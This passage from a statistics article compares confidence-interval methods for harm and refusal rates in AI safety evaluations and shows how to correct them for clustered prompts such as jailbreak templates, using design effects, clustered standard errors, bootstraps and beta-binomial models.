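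They also varied the nominal level from 80% to 99.5% and compared each method's average interval width with its actual coverage. For the same actual coverage, Wald and bootstrap intervals were wider than Wilson and Bayesian ones. Setting a Wald interval's nominal level to 98% in the hope of getting 95% actual coverage is therefore inefficient.

Anglin was interested in the accuracy of text classifiers, so used fixed true rates from 50% to 95%. By symmetry, the analytic intervals' results at 95% also apply to a harm rate of 5%. With fewer than 50 trials, Wald's coverage was often only about 92.5% even at rates of 50% to 70%, and at high rates it was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less.

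In Anglin's simulations, coverage never fell below 95% for Clopper–Pearson or below 92.5% for Agresti–Coull. The lowest coverage for Wilson was 89%. An exact calculation gives Wilson 89.8% coverage for 11 trials at a true rate of 95%, so this is another dip caused by discreteness. Anglin considers all three intervals reasonable and prefers Agresti–Coull for its simplicity.

Arawjo simulated 2,000 data sets for each combination of 12 true rates (2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 80%, 90%, 92%, 95% and 98%) and sample sizes from 10 to 100. Arawjo also drew small random samples from large sets of real benchmark results and treated the rate in the full set as the true rate.

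| Interval | Mean coverage | Worst coverage | Mean width (points) | Mean coverage, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18.2 | 90.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18.3 | 91.0% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 20.9 | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20.2 | 95.6% |
| Bayesian, independent trials | 94.9% | 81.0% | 20.9 | 95.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23.0 | 97.5% |

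Wald does much worse here than in Bowyer and colleagues' experiment, partly because seven of Arawjo's 12 rates are within ten points of 0% or 100%, compared with a fifth of rates drawn uniformly. Wald's average coverage was 69% with 15 trials and 91% with 100. The lowest coverage, 16.6%, is consistent with a test of ten prompts at a true rate of 2%, which finds no events 82% of the time and has an exact Wald coverage of 18%.

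Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for rates. Jeffreys intervals had a slightly better interval score, which is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true rate, but Arawjo preferred a frequentist method for consistency. Wilson's worst-case coverage of 90.8% depends on the lowest true rate simulated, which was 2%. With ten trials, coverage drops to 84% at a true rate just below 1.8%, so Wilson's worst case for harms rarer than 2% is lower than the table shows.

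The ranking of the methods hardly changes with real benchmark results, which give a more realistic mix of true rates. These results don't test the independence assumption, because drawing items at random from a large set makes the trials very nearly independent. Bowyer et al. and Anglin ran separate experiments with clustered data, which a later section covers.

### What a matched prior can show

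The design of Bowyer and colleagues' main experiment guaranteed good coverage for the Bayesian interval. They drew the true rates from a uniform distribution and computed the interval with a uniform prior, so the posterior for a given count is the actual distribution of true rates among simulated tests with that count. A 95% posterior interval therefore contains the true rate in 95% of those tests. Since this holds for every count, it also holds on average, for any number of trials.

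Coverage at a particular rate can still be poor. With ten trials and a true rate of 2%, the uniform-prior interval contains 2% only when no events occur, so its coverage is 82%. This is close to the worst coverage for the Bayesian interval in Arawjo's table.

Bowyer and colleagues also tested Bayesian intervals with mismatched priors. They kept the uniform prior for the analysis but drew the true rates from Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) or Beta(20, 100), which concentrate around 50%, 83% and 17%. The intervals were too wide, but the excess width shrank fairly quickly as the number of trials grew. They got similar results when they fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95%, with 3,000 data sets for each. They conclude that Bayesian coverage generally doesn't fall below the Wald interval's and is often better.

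These checks are reassuring for refusal rates of 10% or more. They provide little evidence about rare harms, because none of the three distributions puts much weight near 0% or 100%, and the most extreme fixed rate corresponds to 5%. A uniform prior gives only a 1% chance that the true rate is below 1%, yet developers often report harm rates in that range.

The exact formula can extend the test to low rates. Suppose each evaluation has 50 trials and the true rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 1%. Average coverage is then 21% for Wald, 87% for the uniform-prior interval, 94% for Wilson, 97% for Jeffreys and 99% for Clopper–Pearson. The uniform-prior interval falls short partly because its lower limit is never below 0.05%, so it always misses a true rate of 0.04%. Setting the lower limit to zero when there are no events fixes this.

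### Average or guaranteed coverage

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether a 95% interval should reach 95% on average or at every true rate. Average coverage is

$$\int_0^1 C(p)\,w(p)\,dp,$$

where *w*(*p*) is the weight given to each true rate. With equal weights, it's the quantity that Bowyer and colleagues' simulation estimates. Guaranteed coverage requires *C*(*p*) to be at least 95% for every *p*, so the worst rate decides.

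Agresti and Coull favour intervals whose coverage is close to 95%, even if it sometimes falls below that. They found that exact intervals tend to cover too much and Wald intervals too little, while Wilson intervals come close to the nominal level even in very small samples. Brown and colleagues also aim for about 95% coverage. They recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they found that Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull perform very similarly, and they recommend Agresti–Coull because it has the simplest form. They left Clopper–Pearson off their short list.

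The argument against Clopper–Pearson intervals is that they are wider than Wilson intervals, by 10% on average in Arawjo's simulations. Since width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, a tester using Clopper–Pearson would need about 20% more prompts to get equally narrow intervals. The extra width protects against dips in coverage, but these may not occur at the model's true rate.

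The argument for guaranteed coverage is that testers don't know the true rate, so they can't tell whether it lies where coverage dips. Coverage can also be poor for uncommon harms even when it is good on average. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) notes that statisticians often regard Clopper–Pearson as the "gold standard", but describes it as generally too conservative unless the sample is quite large.

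Guaranteed coverage matters most when one result decides whether a developer releases a model. Suppose a model passes only if the upper limit of the 95% interval for its harm rate is below 5%. With the Jeffreys interval, a model that gives no harmful answers to 50 prompts passes, with an upper limit of 4.9%. A model with a true harm rate of 5% would pass this 50-prompt test 7.7% of the time, about three times the nominal 2.5%. With Clopper–Pearson, passing requires at least 72 prompts with no harmful answers, and the same model would pass a 72-prompt test 2.5% of the time.

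Wilson would require 73 prompts in this example, but its upper limits can be slightly too low. After 3 harmful answers in 50, Wilson's upper limit is 16.2%. A model with that true rate would produce three or fewer harmful answers in 2.9% of tests, more than the 2.5% intended for each side of a 95% interval. *Locally correct confidence intervals* notes that Wilson's coverage looks better when both limits are judged together than when each is judged separately. A release rule usually depends on only one limit. A developer who needs only an upper limit can use a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson limit, which allows the full 5% error on that side. For 3 harmful answers in 50, this limit is 14.8% instead of the two-sided interval's 16.5%, and the 95% guarantee still holds.

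Average coverage makes more sense for routine monitoring. A team that tracks needless refusals in 40 categories across several model versions computes many intervals at many different true rates, and errors in either direction are about equally serious. With Wilson intervals, the team should expect about two of the 40 to miss the true rate. Clopper–Pearson would reduce that to about one but make every interval wider, which makes real changes between versions harder to see. If the 40 categories are all rare harms, however, the team should average coverage over low rates only before choosing a method.

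*Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) adjusts the Clopper–Pearson interval, using a prior distribution for the true rate to bring average coverage closer to the nominal level. The adjusted intervals are often shorter than competing ones and do particularly well at rates near 0% or 100%. But they lose the Clopper–Pearson guarantee of at least nominal coverage, and their average coverage depends on how well the prior matches the rates that testers encounter.

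## Correcting the interval for related prompts and repeated answers

The formulas for independent trials use only the number of events and the number of trials. A test with 12 harmful answers to 200 unrelated prompts therefore gets the same interval as one with 12 harmful answers to 200 prompts made from 20 jailbreak templates, ten per template. The second test contains much less information about how the model would respond to new templates.

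Safety tests are usually closer to the second kind. Kaur notes that benchmark prompts come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. A template is a fixed text, such as a role-play script, that the tester fills with different requests. If the script gets one harmful request past the model, it will probably get others past it too. Prompts also tend to succeed or fail together when they paraphrase the same request, use attacks from the same family (for example, hiding the request in a code), or concern the same harm topic.

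Repeated answers to the same prompt are often the most closely related trials. Kaur points out that Anthropic's Claude 2 model card records five sampled responses to each of the 328 harmful prompts discussed earlier. For one of the four flagged prompts, about half of the responses were bad. If responses were independent and 1% of them were harmful, only about one prompt in a thousand would produce two or more harmful responses out of five.

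A cluster is a group of related trials. The corrections below are for testers who want their results to hold for new clusters, not just for a fixed list of prompts.

### Measuring how alike the trials are

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between clusters. Suppose each template *j* has its own harm rate *pⱼ*, and the average over all templates is *p*. A single yes-or-no outcome has total variance *p*(1 − *p*), so

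$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_j)}{p(1-p)}.$$

ρ is also the correlation between two trials from the same cluster. It is 0 if all templates are equally likely to work and 1 if each template either always works or never works.

Testers can't compute ρ directly from the measured rates of the templates, because those rates would differ by chance even if all templates were equally risky. One-way analysis of variance separates the two sources of variation. John, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials*, give the formulas for medical trials that test treatments repeatedly on each patient. With *k* clusters, *xⱼ* events in the *mⱼ* trials of cluster *j*, and *x* events in all *n* trials, the mean squares between and within clusters are

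$$MS_b=\frac{1}{k-1}\left[\sum_j\frac{x_j^2}{m_j}-\frac{x^2}{n}\right],\qquad MS_w=\frac{1}{n-k}\left[x-\sum_j\frac{x_j^2}{m_j}\right].$$

With *m* trials in every cluster, *MS<sub>w</sub>* estimates the variance within clusters, and *MS<sub>b</sub>* estimates that variance plus *m* times the variance between clusters. Solving for the between-cluster share gives

$$\hat\rho=\frac{MS_b-MS_w}{MS_b+(m-1)MS_w}.$$

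If cluster sizes differ, (*n* − Σ*mⱼ*²/*n*)/(*k* − 1) replaces *m*.

Suppose one template in the 20-template test produced six of the 12 harmful answers, another produced three, three produced one each, and the other 15 produced none. The mean squares are 0.215 between templates and 0.040 within them, so the estimate of ρ is 0.30. John and colleagues list several other estimators, two of which (Fleiss–Cuzick and Pearson) give 0.29 here.

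### The design effect

The variance of the overall rate follows from ρ. Each trial has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and each pair of trials in the same cluster has covariance ρ*p*(1 − *p*). A cluster of *m* trials contains *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, so its total number of events has variance

$$m\,p(1-p)+m(m-1)\,\rho\,p(1-p)=m\,p(1-p)\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

Adding up *k* independent clusters and dividing by *n*² gives

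$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The first factor is the binomial variance. The second is the design effect, *D*, and dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size:

$$D=1+(m-1)\rho,\qquad n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{D}.$$

With ten prompts per template and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 200 prompts give about as much precision as 54 independent ones. Writing more prompts for the same 20 templates would barely help, because the effective sample size approaches a limit of *k*/ρ, about 67 here, as *m* grows. Spreading the 200 prompts over 100 templates, two to each, would give an effective sample size of about 154 at the same ρ.

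When cluster sizes vary, the exact replacement for *m* in the formula for *D* is Σ*mⱼ*²/*n*, the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen prompt belongs to. Anglin notes that the plain average cluster size is a reasonable substitute. It can be a poor one if a single cluster is much larger than the rest. For example, if AdvBench's 24 bomb-making requests had a ρ of 0.5 and its other 496 prompts were unrelated, the design effect would be 1.53, but the plain average would give only 1.02.

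The same formula shows how much a tester gains from repeated answers. With *K* answers to each of *n* prompts, the variance of the overall rate is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\right].$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the chance of success is uniformly distributed across questions, so that ρ is 1/3. Two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. In this case, 100 prompts therefore never give more precision than 300 independent trials. Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question and computing the standard error from those averages, rather than treating every answer as a separate trial.

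### What ignoring clusters costs

A tester who ignores clustering computes a standard error that is too small by a factor of √*D*. The interval extends 1.96 of these small standard errors either way, which is only 1.96/√*D* true standard errors. In large samples, where the normal curve fits well, its coverage is therefore

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt D}\right)-1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Coverage is 83% at a design effect of 2 and 67% at 4. Wald, Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals converge in large samples, so all of them lose this coverage. Adding more clusters of the same size doesn't restore it, and enlarging the existing clusters makes it worse because *D* grows.

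The next table applies the formula to two of Kaur's illustrations, to three capability tests that Miller analysed using Anthropic models, and to GPT-4's refusals on XSTest's safe prompts.

| Clusters | Average trials per cluster | Design effect | Approximate coverage if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H questions about one passage | 3 | 1.2 | 92% |
| Prompts from one template, with ρ = 0.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 84% |
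| Prompts from one template, with ρ = 0.1 | 25 | 3.4 | 71% |
| Translations of one MGSM maths question | 10 | 3.5 | 70% |
| DROP questions about one passage | 16 | 9.3 | 48% |
| XSTest prompts of one type | 25 | 10.5 | 45% |

Miller reports standard errors, and the design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the naive one. On DROP, a reading test, these were 1.34 and 0.44 points, which gives a design effect of about 9.3. MGSM's design effect implies a ρ of about 0.28, so the 0.3 in the template example is realistic for ten versions of the same task.

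The XSTest figure is the only one in the table from real safety data. GPT-4's refusals were so concentrated in one prompt type that the estimated ρ is 0.40. The 250 prompts provide about as much evidence about new prompt types as 24 independent prompts would. Both the design effect and the coverage are rough estimates because there are only ten prompt types.

### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommended that language model evaluators adopt clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. The method needs no estimate of ρ. If *s<sub>ic</sub>* is the score of trial *i* in cluster *c* and *s̄* is the overall average, the standard error is

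$$SE_{\mathrm{clustered}}=\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_c\Big[\sum_i(s_{ic}-\bar s)\Big]^2}.$$

The inner sum is the number of events in a cluster minus the number expected at the overall rate. The trials' deviations from that rate mostly cancel if trials within a cluster are unrelated, but add up if the trials tend to have the same outcome, and squaring gives these larger sums disproportionate weight.

In the example, each template is expected to produce 0.6 harmful answers. The template with six harmful answers contributes 5.4² = 29.2 to the sum, and the template with three contributes 2.4² = 5.8. The other 18 templates contribute 5.9 in total, which brings the sum to 40.8. The standard error is (√40.8)/200, or 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 under the binomial model.

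Miller then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives an interval of −0.3% to 12.3%. Its width accounts for clustering, but it is still a Wald interval and has the same problems at low rates.

### Wilson on the effective sample size

Survey statisticians faced this problem long before AI evaluators did, because household surveys sample whole neighbourhoods. Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed a simple modification of the exact binomial interval for survey data. The general idea is to compute an ordinary interval as if the test had *n*<sub>eff</sub> independent trials and *n*<sub>eff</sub>p̂ events. This also works with other binomial formulas, including Wilson's.

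For the 20 templates, *n*<sub>eff</sub> is 54.05 and the adjusted count is 3.24. The Wilson interval is 2.1% to 15.7%, compared with 3.5% to 10.2% if the tester ignores clustering. A tester who has computed a clustered standard error can use it to calculate the effective sample size as p̂(1 − p̂)/SE². This gives 55 in the example, almost the same as the value calculated from ρ.

Both routes treat the design effect as known, although the tester estimated it from only 20 templates. Graubard and Korn's method therefore shrinks the effective sample size further, using the *t* distribution, which is wider than the normal curve when data are few. SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, a manual page for a statistics package, gives their factor alongside a variant that Dean and Pagano published in 2015:

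$$\text{Graubard and Korn: }\left(\frac{t_{n-1}}{t_{df}}\right)^2,\qquad \text{Dean and Pagano: }\left(\frac{z}{t_{df}}\right)^2.$$

Here *t* and *z* are the 97.5th percentiles of the *t* and normal distributions. The degrees of freedom, *df*, are the number of clusters minus the number of strata (separate groups from which the tester sampled clusters). With 20 templates and one stratum, *df* is 19 and *t* is 2.09. Dean and Pagano's factor is then 0.877, which reduces the effective sample size from 54.05 to 47.4 and widens the Wilson interval to 2.0%–16.6%. Graubard and Korn's factor is nearly the same, at 0.888. The number of clusters matters much more than the choice of factor. Dean and Pagano's factor is 0.95 with 50 clusters, 0.75 with ten and 0.50 with five.

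### Resampling whole clusters

The ordinary bootstrap draws trials one at a time, which breaks up clusters. A cluster bootstrap draws 20 templates at random with replacement and keeps all ten answers from each. The rest of the procedure stays the same. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a Python library for analysing language model evaluations, includes a cluster bootstrap for repeated answers and for questions that share a passage.

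In the example, the cluster bootstrap interval is 1% to 13%. Its upper limit is well below the adjusted Wilson limit of 16.6% because the resamples can only contain templates that the tester tried. If no template produced a harmful answer, every resample would have a rate of zero, as with the ordinary bootstrap. Anglin addresses this by adding an imaginary cluster with one event and one non-event before resampling.

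After drawing a template, a hierarchical bootstrap also draws ten of that template's answers with replacement. This second step raises the standard error in the example from 3.2 to 3.5 points. The increase partly counts the same noise twice, because chance variation in the answers already makes the templates' measured rates differ. Double counting is worst in small clusters. At ρ = 0.1, the second step adds about 50% to the variance with three trials per cluster and 22% with 30.

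### The beta-binomial model

The methods so far adjust the variance. A beta-binomial model describes the whole distribution of counts. It assumes that each cluster draws its own event probability from a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), and that trials within the cluster are then independent with that probability. The average rate and the intraclass correlation are

$$\mu=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad \rho=\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta+1}.$$

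A rate of 6% and a ρ of 0.3 correspond to α = 0.14 and β = 2.19. Under this model, 77% of templates should yield no harmful answers in ten tries, compared with 54% under the binomial model. The actual share in the example is 75%.

To get an interval, the tester can try each possible average rate and find the ρ that makes the observed counts most probable at that rate. For a 95% interval, the usual cutoff keeps the rates that, with their best ρ, make the counts at least 15% as probable as the best-fitting rate does. For the 20 templates, the interval is 2.0% to 16.0%. It allows for uncertainty about ρ because ρ is fitted again for each rate.

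Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian version. They draw many pairs of an average rate and a concentration *d* (= α + β) from a prior and weight each pair by how probable it makes the observed counts. They then resample the pairs in proportion to their weights and take percentiles of the resampled rates. Their prior is uniform for the rate and exponential with mean 1 for *d*. Since ρ is 1/(*d* + 1), this prior favors strong clustering. The median ρ is 0.59, and ρ has only a 10% chance of being below 0.3 and almost no chance of being below 0.1. A tester with few clusters and good reason to expect a low ρ should use a prior that gives more weight to larger values of *d*.

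| Method | Interval for 12 harmful answers in 200 |
|---|---|
| Wilson, ignoring clusters | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Clustered standard error, ± 1.96 | −0.3% to 12.3% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 1.0% to 13.0% |
| Wilson on effective sample size | 2.1% to 15.7% |
| Wilson with Dean and Pagano's adjustment | 2.0% to 16.6% |
| Clopper–Pearson on effective sample size | 1.4% to 16.0% |
| Beta-binomial likelihood | 2.0% to 16.0% |

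The last four methods in the table give upper limits within one percentage point of each other, and five to six points above the limit calculated without accounting for clusters. A developer that required a harm rate below 12% for release would pass the model if it ignored clustering, but fail it if it used any of the corrections.

### Can a test have 54.05 trials?

Kaur objects to computing a Clopper–Pearson interval on an effective sample size of 54.05, because the interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials. Kaur would report the Clopper–Pearson interval for the actual count and number of prompts, alongside one from a method that models the dependence directly. That method could be a beta-binomial model or generalised estimating equations (GEE), a regression method that can base its standard errors on the variation between clusters.

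Survey researchers, by contrast, don't round effective sample sizes. Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, put unrounded values into Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and other formulas. An example in their *Online Supplement* has 160 people in 32 clusters of five, which gives an effective sample size of 109.67 and an effective count of 24.63 positive answers. The Clopper–Pearson interval is 15.0% to 31.4% and the Wilson interval is 15.7% to 31.1%. SAS offers the same calculation. Fractional counts work in the Clopper–Pearson formula because its limits are percentiles of beta distributions, whose parameters don't have to be whole numbers.

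Kaur is right that the result is no longer exact. Clopper–Pearson guarantees coverage only for binomial counts, and clustered counts aren't binomial, whatever sample size is used in the formula. Rounding to whole numbers doesn't restore the guarantee, and it can move the interval noticeably. In the template example, three events in 54 trials give 1.2% to 15.4% and four give 2.1% to 17.9%, compared with 1.4% to 16.0% without rounding. The objection matters less for the Wilson interval, which is approximate even for binomial counts.

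In this example, the practical difference is small because the beta-binomial interval that Kaur prefers has the same upper limit, 16.0%. Publishing the ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval seems riskier, because a reader who sees the word "exact" may quote it instead of the wider interval beside it. For 12 events in 200 trials, the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from about 3% to 10%. Testers who use the survey method should avoid calling the interval exact and publish the counts for each cluster so that others can fit a beta-binomial model.

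### When there are too few clusters to estimate ρ

In the example, most of the evidence for a ρ of 0.3 comes from one template, which produced six of the 12 harmful answers. Without that template, the estimate falls to 0.09 and the design effect falls from 3.7 to 1.8. If the 12 harmful answers had each come from a different template, the estimate would have been −0.06.

Estimates are this unstable because ρ depends on how much clusters differ, and 20 clusters provide only 20 observations of that, however many prompts each contains. Even for normally distributed scores, the standard error of an estimated ρ would be about

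$$(1-\rho)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]\sqrt{\frac{2}{m(m-1)(k-1)}},$$

or 0.09 in this design. A 95% range for ρ would run from about 0.13 to 0.47, and the design effect could be anywhere from 2.1 to 5.3. Uncommon harms make the estimate worse, because most templates produce no events. If no template does, the data contain no information about ρ at all.

Clustered standard errors have the same weakness, although they don't use an explicit estimate of ρ. When intervals that work well with independent data have low coverage in clustered surveys, Franco and colleagues attribute this mainly to uncertainty about the effective sample size. They therefore assume that ρ is the same in every stratum and estimate it once from all of them. They accept that this assumption is unrealistic, but found that the benefit of a more stable estimate outweighs the possible bias. A safety team could similarly pool ρ across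 harm categories or model versions tested with the same templates. The pooled estimate could be misleading if a new model has been fixed to resist most of the templates and fails on only one or two, since its ρ may then be much higher than that of earlier versions.

Franco and colleagues set negative estimates to zero, and SAS by default caps the adjusted effective sample size at the actual one. The true design effect is below one in a few designs, such as the medical-agent evaluation that gave every patient the same mix of framings. Otherwise, a negative estimate from a small number of clusters is probably noise, and using it would make the interval narrower than the binomial one.

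When there is no data to pool, a tester can show how much the interval depends on ρ. With Dean and Pagano's adjustment, the Wilson interval for the 20 templates is 2.7% to 12.8% at ρ = 0.1, 2.0% to 16.6% at 0.3, and 1.6% to 19.8% at 0.5. Under Kaur's reporting template, testers can give an upper bound on ρ instead of an estimate. The most cautious bound is ρ = 1, which counts each of the 20 templates as a single trial and gives an interval of 1.1% to 26.7%.

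### When groupings overlap

Prompts often belong to several groups at once. The simplest case is nesting, in which each template has several prompts and each prompt has several answers. The tester should cluster by template, the highest level. The clustered standard error adds up all deviations within a template, so it accounts for the similarity between answers to the same prompt. Clustering by prompt would miss the similarity between prompts from the same template.

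Crossed groups are harder. Suppose a tester combines each of 20 templates with each of ten harm topics, for 200 prompts in all. Two prompts can share a template or a topic, and no single set of clusters captures both. If ρ<sub>template</sub> and ρ<sub>topic</sub> are the shares of variance due to each, then with *a* templates and *b* topics the design effect is

$$D=1+(b-1)\rho_{\mathrm{template}}+(a-1)\rho_{\mathrm{topic}}.$$

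With ρ<sub>template</sub> = 0.3 and ρ<sub>topic</sub> = 0.1, the design effect is 5.6 and the effective sample size is 36. Clustering by template alone would give a design effect of 3.7 and overstate the effective sample size as 54. Even a modest topic effect matters, because each topic appears in 20 prompts.

Two-way clustered standard errors account for correlation within templates and within topics without estimating either ρ. The tester adds the variance clustered by template to the variance clustered by topic, then subtracts the variance clustered by each combination of template and topic, which the sum counts twice. The degrees of freedom should be based on the smaller number of groups, here the ten topics.

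This stops working when one way of grouping the prompts produces only a few groups. With four attack families of 50 prompts each and a ρ of 0.1, the effective sample size is 34, and Dean and Pagano's adjustment reduces it to 13. Such a test provides little information about attack families in general. The tester can instead report a separate rate for each family, with an interval that accounts for clustering by template within that family, but these intervals don't apply to families outside the test.

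## How much coverage clustering costs and which corrections restore it

Researchers have measured how much coverage intervals lose when testers ignore clustering, both in simulations and by drawing small tests from large sets of real results. The two kinds of study found very similar losses. They support different corrections, largely because they tested different numbers of clusters.

### Two simulations with different winners

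Bowyer and colleagues used their beta-binomial model to simulate tests in which questions come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage. They computed Wald, bootstrap and Bayesian intervals, each with and without allowing for clusters, along with ordinary Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals. Only the Bayesian interval with a clustered model had the right coverage at every sample size. Clustered standard errors weren't enough to give the right coverage in small tests.

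The Bayesian interval's prior matched the distribution that generated the data, as it did in the experiment with independent trials, and this match guarantees correct average coverage. The prior favours strong clustering. Its median ρ of 0.59 gives a design effect above 6 with ten questions per cluster. If the true ρ were 0.1, the prior would probably make the interval too wide.

Bowyer and colleagues wrote that they knew of no readily available frequentist method for clustered data, so they didn't test a Wilson interval on the effective sample size. Survey software such as SAS and the R function *svyciprop* does offer intervals for clustered proportions, but these methods need enough data to estimate a design effect. Some of the simulated tests had only three questions, which is too few to estimate ρ. A Bayesian interval still works there because the prior supplies the missing information.

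Anglin tested the survey methods in a simulation of a text classifier. The simulated population had 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's accuracy across people had a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which makes ρ about 0.11. Anglin drew 5 to 50 people at random, took an average of 3 or 30 texts from each, and repeated this 1,000 times for each number of people. By symmetry, the results also apply to a harm rate that averages 10% and varies between jailbreak templates as much as accuracy did between people.

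With about 30 texts per person, the ordinary Agresti–Coull interval had only about 65% coverage. The large-sample formula from the previous section also gives 65% for a design effect of 4.3. With 20 people, using the effective sample size raised coverage to 93.0%, and adding Dean and Pagano's adjustment for the number of clusters raised it to 94.7%. Each of these figures has a standard error of less than one percentage point, so the small gap between 93.0% and the intended 95% is probably real.

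With about three texts per person, ignoring clusters reduced coverage much less. Coverage averaged about 92% when individual texts were bootstrapped, again matching the formula's prediction. The adjusted Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals had close to 95% coverage, but Wald intervals still covered too little after the same adjustment.

In another simulation, Anglin drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole population instead of drawing people first, and unadjusted intervals had about 95% coverage. Clusters in the population don't reduce coverage if the tester samples individual trials at random. A tester with prompts from thousands of templates could therefore pick prompts at random and use an ordinary interval for the rate over that collection. Coverage falls when the tester picks a few templates and runs many prompts from each.

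### Cluster and hierarchical bootstraps

In Anglin's results, the hierarchical bootstrap had better coverage than the cluster bootstrap. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, coverage was 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap and 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap. Both figures include Anglin's imaginary cluster. Without that cluster, the cluster bootstrap's coverage never reached 95% and was below 90% with fewer than 20 people.

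The job-search company Indeed found contrary evidence by simulating a classifier with 70% accuracy that gives several answers to each input. With 200 inputs and five answers to each, the cluster bootstrap's intervals covered the true accuracy 95.2% of the time. The hierarchical bootstrap's intervals covered it 98.9% of the time and were 31% wider.

The two results are compatible. The hierarchical bootstrap's double counting adds about 20% to the variance in Anglin's design. Resampling only 20 people makes an interval too narrow, and the extra variance happens to offset this almost exactly. With 200 inputs there is little narrowing to offset, so the interval is too wide. The extra variance also shrinks as the trials in a cluster become more alike. With ten trials per cluster and a ρ of 0.74, it would be only 3%, too little to make up for a shortage of clusters.

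When Indeed also tried replacing the repeated answers to each input with their most common value, coverage fell to 6.7% with three answers and to zero with five, because a majority vote has a different accuracy from a single answer. The same shortcut could hide harmful responses. If each response independently has a 5% chance of being harmful, at least two of three will be harmful only 0.7% of the time.

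### The cost of estimating the design effect

Franco and colleagues simulated household surveys in 648 settings and drew 10,000 samples in each. The samples had 30 to 280 people in clusters of one to seven, the true rates were around 5%, 10% or 30%, and the intracluster correlation ρ was 0.001, 0.1 or 0.25. When they used the true effective sample size, coverage rarely fell far below 95% for intervals other than Wald. When they estimated the effective sample size from the sample, coverage could be too low for every type of interval, especially when the sample was small and the event uncommon.

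Franco and colleagues compared three estimates of the effective sample size. The first uses only the variation between sampled clusters within each stratum. The second applies Dean and Pagano's adjustment to the first. The third uses a single intracluster correlation, ρ, pooled from all four strata. The table, based on their supplement, shows how often coverage fell below 93.5% with clusters of seven. Each percentage combines results for three true rates, four ways of allocating the sample, and six interval formulas.

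| Clusters in the sample | ρ | Sample variation only | With Dean and Pagano's adjustment | Pooled ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.1 | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0.25 | 69% | 15% | 6% |
| 28 | 0.1 | 40% | 6% | 1% |
| 28 | 0.25 | 68% | 32% | 25% |
| 40 | 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 42% | 28% | 24% |

Pooling did at least as well as the adjustment in every row. Neither fully solved the problem at a ρ of 0.25, but the threshold is strict enough that 93.4% coverage counts as a failure. That is a minor shortfall compared with the 65% coverage Anglin found for an uncorrected interval. Franco and colleagues recommend the Wilson or uniform-prior formula, with Jeffreys nearly as good.

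### Real benchmark results with few clusters

The simulations all assumed idealized distributions, whereas Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used real results from two capability benchmarks. The first, GSM-Symbolic, contains school mathematics problems, with many variants of each template. Qiu ran a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, on 20 variants from each of 250 templates. Each simulated test had 100 problems, with 16 answers to each, and Qiu varied only the number of templates the problems came from.

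| Templates × problems per template | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage if clusters are ignored | Coverage of a template bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in all four designs, while the spread of the scores more than tripled. About three quarters of the variance in success between problems came from differences between templates (ρ = 0.74). At that ρ, the large-sample formula predicts 52% coverage for ten templates of ten problems, and the observed coverage was 51%. Coverage was above 95% with 100 templates because the test used a large share of the templates available at each difficulty level, which the ordinary interval doesn't account for.

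The template bootstrap recovered most of the lost coverage but still reached only 85% with ten templates. Ten templates spread over three difficulty levels leave seven degrees of freedom, and if the resampling keeps the levels separate, it understates the variance by about 30%. A calculation with the *t* distribution then predicts a coverage of about 85%, which matches the result. An interval corrected for few clusters, such as Dean and Pagano's, might therefore have done much better, but Qiu didn't test one.

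The second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Qiu used the published results of 129 AI systems to draw tests of 40 tasks from different numbers of repositories. Tasks from one repository were much less alike than problems from one template, with a median ρ of 0.034, so ignoring clusters lowered coverage less. Coverage was 95% for 40 random tasks and 83% for 40 tasks from a single repository.

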